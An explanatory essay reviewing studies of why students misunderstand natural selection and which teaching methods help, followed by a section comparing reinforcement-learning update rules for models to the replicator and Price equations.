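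To test people's understanding of inheritance, Shtulman invented a woodpecker with a one-inch beak whose only food lives an inch and a half under the bark. He asked whether a chick would be more likely to have a longer beak than its parents, a shorter one, or either with equal likelihood. The correct answer is that both are equally likely, because a mutation is no more likely to occur when it would help the bird. About as many people said the beak would be longer as gave the correct answer. Their reason was that the birds needed longer beaks to survive.

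The questions on domestication concerned corn, which people in Central America bred from a wild grass with a handful of small, hard kernels. Someone with a transformational view tends to think that breeders change individual plants or animals, generation after generation, instead of choosing which ones will reproduce. Participants ranked six factors by their importance to the change in corn. Three concern selection: how similar the plants of one generation were, which kernels the growers preferred to plant, and how much of each crop they used for breeding. The other three, sunlight, soil and rainfall, can help a particular plant thrive but don't alter what it passes on.

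Only 31% ranked the three selection factors above the three growing conditions, and 20% did the reverse. There are 20 ways to choose which three of six factors go on top, so random ranking would produce each of these results only 5% of the time. Both were much more common, which suggests that many people in each group were applying an idea rather than guessing. In another question, people had to pick the odd one out among corn bred to have purple kernels, corn genetically engineered to have them, and corn that had them because it grew in special soil. The variational answer is the last, because its offspring won't be purple.

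The remaining topics gave similar results. Only 38% said that humans share an ancestor with all nine organisms on a list that included lemurs, bees, algae and daffodils. People have little reason to expect extinction if they think species change when they need to. When participants arranged bacterial fossils into a family tree, 40% did not allow for a branch that had died out.

On at least five of the six topics, 71% of participants leaned the same way, variational or transformational. If each lean had been decided by a coin toss, about 22% would have done so. But the 71% includes people who knew biology well and did well throughout, so it doesn't show that the others shared a theory. Shtulman therefore used a statistical method that groups people with similar answers, which produced three groups. Their average scores on each topic, on a scale from −5 to 5, were as follows.

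| Topic | Variational (11 people) | Mixed (15) | Transformational (19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | 2.8 | −1.7 | −1.8 |
| Inheritance | 2.5 | 1.4 | −2.4 |
| Adaptation | 5.0 | 1.4 | −4.5 |
| Domestication | 4.0 | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| New species | 4.4 | −1.3 | −2.6 |
| Extinction | 3.1 | −0.5 | −2.3 |

The variational group consisted of all three biologists and only eight of the 42 students. The mixed group did significantly better than the transformational group only on inheritance and adaptation. The adaptation questions asked which everyday event was most like Darwin's explanation. For example, a youth basketball team might score more points this season because the players grew, because anyone who plays for longer improves, because everyone practised harder, or because more people tried out for the same number of places. Only the last involves selection. Eleven of the 15 people in the mixed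 group chose the selection answer on at least three of the five adaptation questions, while nobody in the transformational group chose it more than once.

Yet the mixed group did about as badly as the transformational group on the questions about variation, which included shading the moths. Shtulman suggests that students in the mixed group had learned two rules, "survival of the fittest" and "acquired traits are not inherited", but still thought that the whole species changes together. Students like these could do well on an exam that tested those rules.

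Some people also believed in evolution without understanding it. Twelve of the 19 people in the transformational group agreed that natural selection is the best explanation of adaptation, and one of the 11 in the variational group denied that evolution had happened at all.

### Tempting wrong answers

A teacher with a large class can't interview everyone or score 45 sheets of shaded moths. Anderson, Fisher and Norman (2002), in *Development and Evaluation of the Conceptual Inventory of Natural Selection*, offered a quicker alternative, with 20 multiple-choice questions on ten ideas. The questions concern real finches, guppies and lizards that biologists have studied. The wrong options come from mistakes that students actually make, so a student with a common misconception will find an answer that sounds right. One item in *Samples questions for the Conceptual Inventory of Natural Selection-Abbreviated*,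 from a shortened version of the test, asks how a population of finches changes as it evolves. The options amount to these:

- Each finch's traits change over time.
- The proportions of finches with different traits change.
- Mutations happen to meet the finches' changing needs.
- The environment causes particular mutations that help individual finches survive and reproduce.

The second answer is correct. The first is the transformational view. In the third, need is a cause, and in the fourth, the environment produces exactly the mutations that would help.

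Anderson and colleagues gave the full test to 206 students at a Californian community college before they had studied the topic. On average, students answered 46% of the questions correctly. Only 18% correctly answered the finch question about how a population changes, and only 14.5% correctly answered the one about where new variation comes from. Blind guessing among the four options would give 25%, so many of these students must have been drawn to the wrong answers. Some students ran short of time, but that is unlikely to explain the low scores on these two questions, which were the fourth and sixth on the test.

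In an earlier trial, a student whom the researchers call Kim picked an answer about the finches' need to eat different foods. She explained that the finches would die if they couldn't eat, so their beaks had to change, and she thought "need" was the key word. She was right that finches die without food, but she wrongly supposed that this danger changes the beaks of the finches facing it. Instead, some finches die and others survive to breed.

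Students in a larger sample had trouble with the same topics. *Prevalence of Teleological and Lamarckian Misconceptions of Natural Selection Among College Students* analysed answers from 1,192 students in an introductory course for people not majoring in biology. The hardest topics included how a population changes, where variation comes from and which variation offspring can inherit.

*Understanding Natural Selection* brings together surveys that used other tests and show how common particular errors are. Kampourakis and Zogza tested 100 Greek pupils aged 14 and 15, of whom 53% explained adaptation as purposeful change to meet a need. Another 16% explained it by use and disuse, the idea that organs grow with use or shrink without it and that offspring inherit these changes. Only 2% used natural selection. Among 71 Brazilian high-school teachers, 41% suggested that individual organisms evolve.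 In New York, about a quarter of 167 trainee teachers explained change by need, and those training to teach biology had much the same misconceptions as the rest.

The share of people who understand natural selection depends heavily on how strictly researchers define understanding. Greene tested 322 American students training to be teachers and judged that 3% had a true understanding and 43% a functional one. Some groups do well under any definition. Anderson and colleagues interviewed seven advanced ecology students, looked for weaknesses in their understanding, and found few.

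Experts can spread these errors too. *Understanding Natural Selection* quotes a page where the US National Institutes of Health wrote that microbes faced with a drug evolve ways to resist it "by changing their genetic structure". The microbes that survive a drug are mostly ones that already happened to be resistant, but this wording makes it sound as if microbes change themselves in response to the threat.

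### Why students make these mistakes

Psychologists have offered three main explanations for why students misunderstand natural selection: that people tend to explain things by their purpose, that they believe each species has an essence, and that they misjudge what kind of process selection is.

#### A pull toward purposes

Kelemen (2019) argues in *The Magic of Mechanism* that common-sense ideas that work well in daily life can also produce stubborn misconceptions in science. On this account, a student who wonders why a woodpecker has a long beak quickly finds a purpose, reaching insects, and either stops there or treats the purpose as a cause, saying that the beak grew because the bird needed it.

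The large number of need-based explanations supports this account, as does the finding that hurried scientists accepted more false purpose explanations. The habit also persists after much schooling. Pedersen and Halldén had 16 Swedish pupils write essays at age 13 and again at age 16. Thirteen of the pupils gave purpose explanations the first time, and 14 did the second time.

However, a liking for purpose explanations can't by itself produce the error, because such explanations can be correct, as the one for the lemurs' eyes was. Most students also don't seem to imagine animals trying to adapt. The least popular answer to the basketball question was that everyone had practised harder.

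Kelemen's account can reasonably explain why someone who thinks in terms of purposes would shade five moths the same grey. All the moths have the same need, so if needs cause changes, all of them should change. The account does less to explain why some students denied sharing an ancestor with a daffodil.

#### A belief in species essences

Shtulman traces the errors to essentialism, the assumption that a hidden inner nature makes each animal the kind of animal it is. Children as young as four reason this way, and researchers have found the same assumption among Maya children in Mexico and children in Brazil. The assumption is useful for most purposes, since what is true of one tiger is usually true of the next. But if all tigers share an essence, the differences between them look like minor flaws, and a species can change only if its essence does, so the change would appear in every member.

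This one idea explains the uniform rows of moths, the faith in good soil and the reluctance to accept that we share an ancestor with daffodils, though none of these is obviously about purpose. A single statistical factor captured 65% of the variation in people's scores across the six topics, as we would expect if one underlying view shaped their answers. Shtulman and Schulz reported more direct support in 2008. Students who recognised how much the members of a species vary were more likely to understand selection. This is a correlation, however, and learning about selection may instead teach people to notice variation.

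The 2006 study, though, inferred essentialism from the errors without measuring it separately. The scoring may also have made the errors look more uniform than they were. On the basketball question, for instance, growth, experience and hard work are different causes, but all three counted as transformational. Students in the transformational group rarely stuck to one kind of answer, so they may have shared little more than the lack of any idea of selection. Many students also know that animals of one kind differ. On the two inventory questions about variation within a population, 81% and 52% of the Californian students chose the right answer. Someone who favors the essentialist explanation can reply that these students see the variation but don't think it matters.

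Southerland and colleagues argued in 2001 that students have no theory of evolution and make up an answer on the spot, often from the rule of thumb that need brings change. In interviews, students' answers can be hesitant and inconsistent, and can change with the kind of organism, which fits this view. Shtulman grants that few of his participants had thought about these questions before, and that they had a theory only in a loose sense. Still, improvisation alone doesn't easily explain the composition of the mixed group.

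#### The wrong kind of process

Chi (2005), in *Commonsense Conceptions of Emergent Processes*, explains the errors without giving living things any special role. She distinguishes emergent processes from direct ones, in which parts with distinct jobs together produce the overall result. For example, blood circulates because the heart pumps it and valves stop it from flowing back. The parts act in order, and the blood moves in the direction the heart pushes it.

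When dye spreads through water, by contrast, no part has the role of spreading it. The dye and water molecules all move at random. At first, more dye molecules leave the dark side than return to it, because more of them are there, so the colour evens out, though the molecules keep moving afterwards. Students often describe such events as though they were direct. One eighth-grader, asked how gases change places in the lungs, said that carbon dioxide "wants to get out into a lower concentration".

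The parts of a direct process tend to do what the whole does, but the parts of an emergent process may do something different. A traffic jam can creep backwards while every car in it moves forwards, and a population of moths can darken while no moth changes colour. A student who expects the parts to match the whole will conclude that each moth is getting darker.

Chi's best evidence is that students find direct processes much easier to learn. She and her colleagues had 24 eighth-graders read a textbook passage on blood circulation. Half first believed that blood runs in a single loop from the heart to the body and back. Afterwards only one still thought so, and 71% understood that there is a second loop through the lungs. When a class of 100 tenth-graders studied diffusion from an earlier edition of the same textbook, only about three gained a sound understanding of it.

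The gap is striking, but the two studies used different students, tasks and scoring. More than half of the 24 students also explained the passage to themselves as they read, which may have helped them. Both topics also differ considerably from natural selection. Chi wrote that her group had not yet tested the claim systematically. *Individualistic and collective causal knowledge structures for understanding sequential and emergent processes* (2023) updates the account and extends the claim to examples such as the spread of Covid-19, but still presents it as a hypothesis.

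Natural selection also only partly fits Chi's description of an emergent process. Students misunderstand diffusion when they divide the molecules into two groups with different roles, but to understand the moths they have to divide the population into dark and light, because the two survive at different rates. Chi does allow that an emergent process may lack some of the features on her list.

#### Telling the explanations apart

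The three explanations overlap. "The woodpeckers needed longer beaks, so their beaks grew" fits all of them, because it gives a purpose, treats the woodpeckers as a single thing, and presents a change in the whole as a change in every part. The explanations would be easier to tell apart in cases that don't involve species. An essentialist about animals has no particular reason to misunderstand a traffic jam or the training of an AI model, but someone who takes every process to be direct would be expected to misunderstand both.

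None of these studies directly compares the three explanations. Shtulman's covers the widest range of the errors he found, and Kelemen's best explains why students appeal to need so often. Chi's has the least direct evidence from natural selection, but it is the only one that also explains students' difficulty with diffusion.

### Correct and intuitive ideas in the same person

The mixed group in Shtulman's study had learned some correct rules but still held the view that those rules contradict. An older Israeli study by Jungwirth, which *Understanding Natural Selection* summarises, found something similar. School and university students were given descriptions of how a trait had evolved and could choose more than one. Most who chose a description that didn't attribute human-like intentions to the organism also chose one that did. Further testing showed that most students took the descriptions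 with human-like intentions literally.

The intuitive ideas may persist into old age. In *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, Shtulman and Harrington (2016) asked younger and older adults to judge scientific statements as fast as they could. The statements covered ten areas of knowledge, including evolution and astronomy. Some agreed with intuition, such as that the Moon goes round the Earth, and others went against it, such as that the Earth goes round the Sun. Both age groups were slower and less accurate on statements that went against intuition, even though they had learned the science long before. The delay could mean that these statements are simply harder to think about, but it is also what one would expect if the earlier ideas were still there and people had to overrule them.

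People can hold both kinds of idea without feeling that they conflict. Shtulman and Lombrozo point out that people can explain the same thing, such as an illness or an adaptation, in several ways. Darwin explained the poor sight of some burrowing rodents by natural selection, but he attributed the blindness of cave animals entirely to disuse, because he couldn't see how useless eyes would harm an animal living in the dark.

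If people can draw on both ideas, a test may partly measure which one the question brings to mind. When Kampourakis and Zogza tested 98 Greek ninth-graders, the share who explained a trait by natural selection ranged from 2% to 40%, depending on how much information the question gave.

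## Which ways of teaching natural selection work

Some students have trouble with natural selection because they reject evolution. Others accept it but think it works by giving organisms what they need. The two groups would need different teaching, so *Teleological reasoning, not acceptance of evolution, impacts students' ability to learn* (Barnes, Evans and colleagues, 2017) examined which problem hinders learning more.

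They followed university students through a one-semester course in evolutionary medicine, which uses evolution to explain why bodies are vulnerable to disease. On the first day 190 students filled in a survey, and 129 gave complete answers on both the first and last days. Both times, students took the 20-question Conceptual Inventory of Natural Selection and rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with three statements that treat evolution as aiming at something: that evolutionary changes arise in response to organisms' needs, that natural selection shapes health and longevity, and that it shapes healthy inclinations. Over the semester, the average test score rose from 14.1 to 16.4, and average agreement with the statements fell from 3.80 to 2.44.

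Barnes and colleagues then predicted the final test scores from seven measures together. One was the first-day score, so the other six predict how much students learned given where they started. Students who agreed more with the purpose statements learned less. The standardised coefficient was −0.24, which means that students one standard deviation higher in agreement finished about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on the test than classmates with the same values on the other measures. Each extra point of agreement went with 0.81 fewer correct answers. The coefficient for acceptance of evolution was −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. Students' religiosity and their parents' attitudes predicted whether they accepted evolution, but not how much they learned.

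This result could mean that purpose thinking gets in the way of learning, but it could also mean that learning lowered agreement. The researchers measured agreement on the last day of the course, and a student who has understood natural selection will reject the idea that needs cause changes. The researchers took the three statements from mistakes that students had made in earlier years, so the lectures probably dealt with them directly. The inventory also offers need-based wrong answers, so the two measures partly test the same thing.

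The result on acceptance may not hold for people who strongly reject evolution, because few of the students did. Their average acceptance at the start was 4.11 out of 5. A better test of whether purpose thinking blocks learning would be to change how some students think about purposes and see whether they then learn more.

### Teaching the mechanism to young children

Kelemen and her colleagues start teaching natural selection much earlier, before children have spent years explaining adaptation by purpose. She compares it to learning a second language. The first language never goes away, but the second is often easier to use for someone who starts early and practises. Primary schools tend to teach separate facts (for example, that animals vary and that their traits suit their surroundings) and leave the mechanism for secondary school. Kelemen worries that children will meanwhile connect the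 facts in their own way, often by appealing to purpose.

Her group wrote a picture book about piloses, an invented species that resembles anteaters. The story goes through the mechanism one fact at a time:

1. Piloses differ. Most have wide trunks, and a few have thinner ones.
2. The climate becomes much hotter, and the insects they eat move into deep, narrow tunnels.
3. Piloses with thinner trunks can still reach the insects, while those with wider trunks get little food.
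4. The well-fed piloses are healthier, have more energy, live longer and have more young.
5. The young inherit their parents' kind of trunk.
6. Over many generations, thinner trunks become the usual kind.

No pilose's trunk ever changes shape. The writers left out all mention of wants and purposes, even sentences such as "thinner trunks help get food", because earlier work had found that such statements made children less sensitive to differences within a species. They wrote "thinner" and "wider" so that children would picture a range of trunks rather than two kinds of animal.

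In the first studies, a researcher read the book to one child at a time. Nearly all the seven- and eight-year-olds and many of the five- and six-year-olds followed the explanation. The older children could also apply it to new animals.

*Teaching natural selection in early elementary classrooms* (Brown, Ronfard and Kelemen, 2020) tested whether ordinary teachers could use the book too. Six teachers in Massachusetts tried it with 12 classes of second and third graders. Four had attended a two- to three-hour training session and passed on the main points to the other two.

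After the reading, each child took charge of one pilose. When the weather changed, each pilose with a skinny trunk had two young, while those with wide trunks had one or none. The class repeated this for three generations and graphed the numbers. Suppose a class starts with two skinny-trunked piloses and 16 wide-trunked ones, and half the wide-trunked ones have one young each in every generation. The number with skinny trunks goes from 2 to 4, 8 and 16, while the number with wide trunks goes from 16 to 8, 4 and 2. The skinny-trunked share rises from 11% to 89%, so children can see that a population changes even though no animal in it does.

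Before and after the lesson, the children wrote about invented animals that were not in the book. One was the orped, a monkey-like creature whose arms had become longer over the centuries, after the fish it ate began to swim near the riverbed. To get credit for a population-based understanding, a child had to answer at least five of six factual questions correctly, justify the answers, explain that some animals survived better than others because of the trait, and show no misconceptions. The table gives the percentage of the 220 children whose answers showed each idea. A child could show more than one misconception.

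| Idea in the child's answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Population-based understanding | 2 | 53 |
| Any misconception | 85 | 23 |
| The animals changed from one form to another | 55 | 12 |
| The animals got the trait as they grew up | 43 | 11 |
| The trait arose because it was useful or needed | 25 | 5 |

The 53% includes many children who understood only part of the mechanism. About a third of all the children also explained that the better-fed animals had more young, and only nine of the 220 extended this explanation over several generations.

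There was no comparison class, but the exercise took only two or three days, too short for many children to have picked up natural selection elsewhere. Practice may have helped a little, since the second booklet had the same structure as the first, but it is unlikely to explain a rise from four children to 117. The design does not show whether the book or the game contributed more to the rise.

#### Children who began with purposes

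Children who started with purpose thinking were about as likely to reach a population-based understanding as children who started with other misconceptions, after Brown and colleagues took account of how many biological facts the children knew. Of the 188 children who had a misconception at the start, 61 mentioned a purpose or need, and the other 127 said only that the animals changed or grew. If purpose thinking were a special obstacle, the 61 should have learned less.

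This does not show that purpose thinking is harmless. The children who mentioned purposes knew more biology at the start, answering 3.2 of the six factual questions correctly on average, compared with 1.7 for the others. They may have been working hardest to make sense of the facts. A child who wrote that the orpeds' arms grew longer may well have meant "so that they could reach the fish" and left this out because the pictures made it obvious. If so, both groups had purposes in mind, and comparing them cannot show whether such ideas hinder learning. For a teacher, a seven-year-old who says "so that" is no more of a worry than one who says that the animals just changed.

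### Telling students about their own thinking

The storybook leaves purposes out, but with older students a teacher can discuss purpose-based thinking openly. A professor at a public liberal arts college in the southeastern United States did this in a course on evolution and human health. Lectures presented purpose-based explanations of things like the giraffe's neck alongside correct ones. In three weekly quizzes, students picked out purpose-based statements and rewrote them with the right mechanism. In discussions, they looked for such statements in the readings, each other's comments and what the professor said.

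The evaluation, published in 2022, compared 51 students in the evolution course with 32 in the same professor's physiology course, which did not set out to teach evolution. In the evolution course, average agreement with false purpose statements fell from 3.0 to 2.0 on a five-point scale, and scores on the natural selection inventory rose from 9.0 to 10.3 out of 14. The inventory scores exclude six questions that involved purposes, which the researchers removed so that the two measures would not overlap. The physiology students did not change significantly on either measure.

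The physiology group makes it unlikely that the gains came just from taking the same test twice. But the evolution students had also been taught evolution for a semester, so the comparison cannot show that discussing purposes helped. Students also chose their courses rather than being randomly assigned. Unlike Barnes and colleagues, the researchers found no significant link between purpose thinking at the end of the course and final scores after controlling for other measures, but with only 48 complete sets of answers they could have missed a modest one.

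A 2023 analysis covered 48 students from the evolution course, apparently the same ones. It compared 15 who said God created the world with 31 who said the world was the product of purely natural forces. The two groups' agreement with purpose statements fell by similar amounts, and their understanding of natural selection rose by similar amounts. However, the creationist students finished with lower scores than the others had started with. More religious students also had lower final scores, even after the analysis accounted for their starting scores. Barnes and colleagues had not found this in their larger group. The 2023 analysis had no comparison course, so it shows that creationist students can improve during such a course but not what made them improve.

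Students found it hard to stop thinking of evolution as having a purpose. In written reflections, 71% said that thinking this way was easier, and one wrote, "I'm still slipping".

#### A randomised trial in Germany

Better evidence comes from a trial that assigned students at random. Hartelt and Martens summarise it for NARST, an association for research on science teaching, in *Students’ knowledge and awareness of intuitions support scientific understanding of evolution*, and published the full results in the *Journal of Research in Science Teaching* in 2024. Their main finding was that students gained more from learning about their own thinking than from extra lessons on the science.

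A companion paper, *Self-regulatory and metacognitive instruction regarding student conceptions* (Hartelt and Martens, 2024), describes the set-up. The 602 biology students, whose average age was 17, worked alone at computers. All wrote an explanation of an evolutionary change and then worked through a simulation of natural selection in which die rolls decided whether mutations appeared. Hartelt and Martens had randomly assigned the students to do one of two further activities, both, or neither.

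In one activity, students checked their own earlier explanations against a list of seven scientific ideas, such as competition and inherited variation, and three intuitive ones: that evolution has a goal, that organisms change on purpose, and that a whole species changes together. They coloured in each idea they had used. For example, one student had written that the cheetah "had to change in such a way that it became more competitive", and correctly marked this as goal-directed.

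The other activity taught students where intuitive explanations work and where they don't. "He exercises in order to get bigger muscles" is a good explanation because people act for goals, but "The virus mutated in order to become more contagious" is a bad one because a mutation has no goal. Students who didn't do either activity spent the time on more evolution content, so any advantage for the activities can't come from extra teaching time.

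Afterwards, students explained how two animal traits had evolved, such as the anteater's long tongue. Those who had marked their own work used more scientific ideas than those who hadn't, but just as many intuitive ones. Those who had learned where intuitive explanations are appropriate used more scientific ideas and fewer intuitive ones. *Enhancing Self-Regulation of Intuitive Thinking in The Context of Evolution* (Hartelt and Martens, 2024) found that these students were also better at spotting misleading wording and more often reported holding back an intuitive thought.

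Students may have learned only which phrases to avoid, which could explain the drop in intuitive ideas. But that would not explain the extra scientific ideas well, because students had to come up with those themselves, and the students who did not mark their own work had studied the same list of scientific ideas.

A smaller concern is that the results leave out some students. Hartelt's *Evolution Education Resource*, which describes the activities for teachers, lists 730 participants, not 602. Hartelt and Martens excluded students who missed a lesson, which probably explains the difference. Excluding students after random assignment can make groups unequal, but the four groups stayed close in size and had similar scores before the lessons.

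Students found marking their own work mentally demanding, which cancelled out part of its benefit, while learning where intuitive explanations are appropriate did not add to their mental effort. Neither activity made students less confident that they could explain evolution, even though both drew attention to mistakes they might be making.

### Removing purpose talk or learning to manage it

Some science educators argue that students should learn to manage their purpose thinking, rather than be forbidden to say "in order to" in biology lessons. To do this, students need to know what a purpose explanation is, recognise one in an unfamiliar form, and use the theory of natural selection to decide whether it is acceptable. "Gazelles mutated to become faster" is never acceptable, but "Gazelles evolved in order to be faster" might be, depending on what the speaker means, as with Kampourakis's brown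 beetles.

One reason to prefer this approach is that biologists think about purposes too. Asking what a grasshopper's colour seems designed for soon leads to an idea to test, such as that it hides the insect from predators. Another reason is that a ban may only teach students to hide what they think, so the teacher cannot correct it. *Evolution Education Resource* adds that getting rid of intuitive ideas is neither possible nor desirable, because they resist change and are useful elsewhere.

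The American college course shows why managing purpose talk is harder than banning it. One student said that walking on two legs evolved so that early humans could move more efficiently, and the class concluded that this wrongly gave evolution a goal. Students also objected to an assigned book's claim that adaptations "evolve to promote health, longevity, and happiness" only when these lead to more surviving offspring. The class decided that this sentence was fine because the rest of the passage described selection. The two sentences sound much alike, so a teacher has to understand selection well to judge them, and many teachers share their students' misconceptions.

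The German trial supports teaching students to manage purpose thinking rather than giving them more content. It had no group whose teachers banned purpose talk, so it cannot show that managing works better than banning. The storybook is compatible with either approach, because its writers kept purposes out of their explanation but nobody stopped the children from mentioning them.

### Which parts of a lesson make the difference

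The evidence of a causal effect is clearest for the two German activities because they were tested with random assignment. Both warned about purposes, intentions and the idea that a whole species changes together, so the trial can't show which warning mattered most or which explanation of students' errors is right.

The storybook lesson as a whole very probably caused the children's gains, but it is harder to say which parts were necessary. Kelemen thinks the lesson worked mainly because it explained a complete mechanism, with each fact connected to the next. She cites controlled evidence from another topic. Third graders who learned how germs spread, including that germs are alive, were more likely than comparison groups to wash their hands before preparing food.

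The evidence on wording is mixed. Avoiding statements about what a trait is for seems to help children notice variation. But Brown and colleagues also cite an experiment by Legare, Lane and Evans suggesting that hearing about an animal's needs did little to stop young children from learning individual ideas about evolution. Perhaps the wording matters less when the story also gives the correct mechanism.

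Active lessons about people may not be the best choice either, although many educators recommend active participation and material that relates to students' own lives. Buchan, Hejmadi and colleagues (2020), in *A RCT for assessment of active human-centred learning*, tested this advice in a randomised trial on evolution and got the best results from teacher-led lessons with examples from other species. This is a reason not to assume that the pilose game was essential, or that the evolutionary medicine course worked because it was about human health.

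The longest follow-ups lasted only a few months. Seven- and eight-year-olds who heard the storybook from a researcher could still apply the explanation up to three months later. In another study, classes compared two storybooks about animals and food, and more than a month later the children could use what they had learned to explain adaptations to predators. In the German trial, 400 of the 602 students took a test 6 to 11 weeks after the lessons, and the activities still had a benefit. Brown and colleagues tested their classes only within a few days of the lesson, and the studies of American college courses did not follow students past the end of the semester.

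Kelemen's case for starting early depends on the effects lasting for years. She and her colleagues expect children to slip back into intuitive explanations unless schools return to the mechanism repeatedly. The storybook studies have not followed children long enough to know whether the effects last that long.

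## How far training a model resembles natural selection

The moth population described earlier darkened without any moth changing colour, because dark moths survived more often. Reinforcement learning changes a model's answers in a similar way, by making high-scoring answers more common. How similar the two processes are depends on the update rule, and we can check this using an equation from evolutionary theory.

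### The replicator equation

The replicator equation describes how the shares of competing types change in a population:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of type i, fᵢ is its fitness, which in this equation means its growth rate, and f̄ is the population's average fitness. The left-hand side is the rate at which the share changes. A type's share grows when its fitness is above average and shrinks when it is below. The factor xᵢ appears because only existing members can reproduce, so a type that starts at zero stays there.

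The ratio of dark to light moths grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so their growth rates differ by ln 1.1, or about 0.095. When 10% of the moths are dark, their fitness is 0.086 above the average, and their share starts rising at 0.1 × 0.086, or 0.86 percentage points per generation. The rise speeds up slightly as dark moths become more common, and after one generation their share is 10.9%, the same as in the original calculation.

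Now take a model that chooses action A 10% of the time and action B 90% of the time. A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0. One learning rule multiplies each action's probability by exp(η × reward), where η sets the size of the step, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With η = ln 1.1, the calculation is:

- A: 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.11
- B: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- New probability of A: 0.11/1.01 = 10.9%

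The result matches the moths exactly, because 0.11/1.01 equals 55/505. Multiplying by exp(η × reward) has the same effect as unequal survival, and rescaling has the same effect as working out each colour's share of the survivors. Computer scientists call this rule Hedge or multiplicative weights. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) describes its equivalence to the step-by-step version of the replicator equation as well known. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) credits Börgers and Sarin (1997) with an early link of this kind, in which a learning rule turns into the replicator equation as its steps become very small.

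### Why the usual update is slower

Language models usually give each option a score and turn the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the score. A plain policy-gradient step changes the scores in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. For an action with probability π, the change is:

change in score = η × π × (reward − average reward)

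In the example, the average reward is 0.1. A's score rises by 0.095 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.0086, and B's score falls by the same amount. The ratio of A to B therefore grows by a factor of only 1.017, and A's probability rises to about 10.2% instead of 10.9%.

The difference comes from the π in the formula. Without it, each score would change by η × (reward − average reward), which would match the replicator equation. With the plain step, a rare action's probability changes slowly both because there is little probability to multiply and because its score moves more slowly. This matters most for very rare actions. The table shows how many updates it takes for A to become the more likely action, with the same rewards and η.

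| Starting probability of A | Multiplying and rescaling | Plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | about 70 |
| 1% | 49 | about 570 |
| 0.1% | 73 | about 5,300 |

Hennes and colleagues showed the practical effect in a coin-matching game. The learner wins by choosing the same side as its opponent, which plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. By the switch, the plain policy gradient had made tails rare, so the learner was slow to return to it. Adding a third option that always lost made the delay much longer. The multiplying rule adapted quickly in both versions. Hennes and colleagues then removed the extra factor from the policy gradient by changing one line of code, and the new method learned faster in small versions of poker and another card game.

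However, this fix has a drawback when the learner can only try one action at a time. An action with a probability of 10% comes up about once in ten tries, so it has to count ten times as much when it does to match the replicator equation on average. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that this correction cancels out in the plain policy gradient but not in the replicator version, whose updates are noisier as a result. Moths don't have this problem, because every moth of both colours faces the birds in every generation.

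Measuring the size of a step differently also recovers the match. The plain gradient measures a step by how far the scores move, while the natural gradient measures it by how much the probabilities change, and counts a change of one percentage point as larger for a rare action than for a common one. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that with softmax, natural-gradient updates are identical to multiplicative weights. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the same formula for tasks that involve a sequence of actions, except that the total reward expected after an action replaces its immediate reward.

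#### The method used for language models

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a standard method for training language models. The model writes several answers to one question, and answers that score above the group's average become more likely. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) likens this to natural selection, though its formula for GRPO differs from the replicator equation. If x is the probability of a right answer, the replicator equation makes x change at a speed proportional to x(1 − x). In the paper's simplest case, the speed is proportional to the square of x(1 − x) under a plain policy gradient, and to its 1.5th power under GRPO with a perfect checker. GRPO's exponent is lower than the plain policy gradient's because GRPO divides the scores by their spread, which enlarges the updates when right answers are rare.

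Rad and colleagues also worked out what happens when the checker makes mistakes. As long as it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, the wrong answers die out, and the mistakes mainly slow this down. If it accepts wrong answers more often, the right ones die out instead. As with moths, whatever does better under the actual conditions spreads. The team saw the same switch from right answers to wrong ones when they deliberately corrupted the rewards while training a model to write Python code.

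Unlike natural selection, training can favour the more common of two equally successful behaviours. Under the replicator equation, two equally fit types keep the same ratio to each other. Chance can still eliminate one of two equally fit types of moth, but it does not change their shares on average. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove for a simple model that under the plain policy gradient, the more common of two equally good behaviours pulls further ahead. In Rad and colleagues' analysis of GRPO, the right answer that starts out most likely eventually displaces all the other right answers. This kind of training may therefore reduce variety even among behaviours that earn equal reward.

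### Two ways for an average to change

The biologist Steven Frank argues that learning and selection have much more in common than one rule. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from the Price equation, which splits any change in a population's average into two parts:

change in average trait = Cov(w, θ) + E(w Δθ)

Here θ is the value of a trait, such as darkness, and w is relative fitness, or how well a member does compared with the average. Cov(w, θ), the covariance of fitness and the trait, is the change that comes from some members leaving more descendants than others. E(w Δθ) is the change that comes from the trait's value changing in members or their descendants. The variational view of evolution describes the first change, and the transformational view describes the second.

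If a dark moth counts as 1 and a light one as 0, the covariance is 0.0089. This accounts for the entire rise from 10% to 10.9%, and the other part is zero because no moth changes colour and the young inherit their parents' colour. The covariance also equals the variance in colour, 0.09, multiplied by the difference in relative fitness between dark and light moths, 0.099. This looks a lot like gradient descent, which multiplies a slope by a step size, except that the step size is set by the variation in the population rather than chosen by an engineer. If only 1% of the moths were dark, the variance would be 0.0099, and the same survival advantage would move the average about a ninth as fast.

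Frank extends this to a general formula in which a change equals a force, usually the slope of performance, multiplied by a "metric" that rescales the step, plus a bias term and random noise. One example of bias is momentum, which carries earlier steps over into the next one. He shows that the formula covers natural selection, gradient descent, Newton's method for finding the best value of a function, and Bayesian updating of beliefs.

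The formula is useful for comparing what supplies the slope and what sets the step in different methods. It is weaker evidence that training resembles selection in particular, because it fits nearly everything that improves in steps. Frank describes it as a way of dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis.

A single network is a population with one member, so it has no variation. The covariance in the Price equation is therefore zero, and the whole of a gradient descent update falls in the transformational part. Frank gets from populations to single networks by shrinking the variation to a point and using the slope at that point in place of the population's statistics. The mathematics works, but the result no longer includes what biologists usually mean by selection, which is that some members reproduce more than others.

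### Going downhill by mutation

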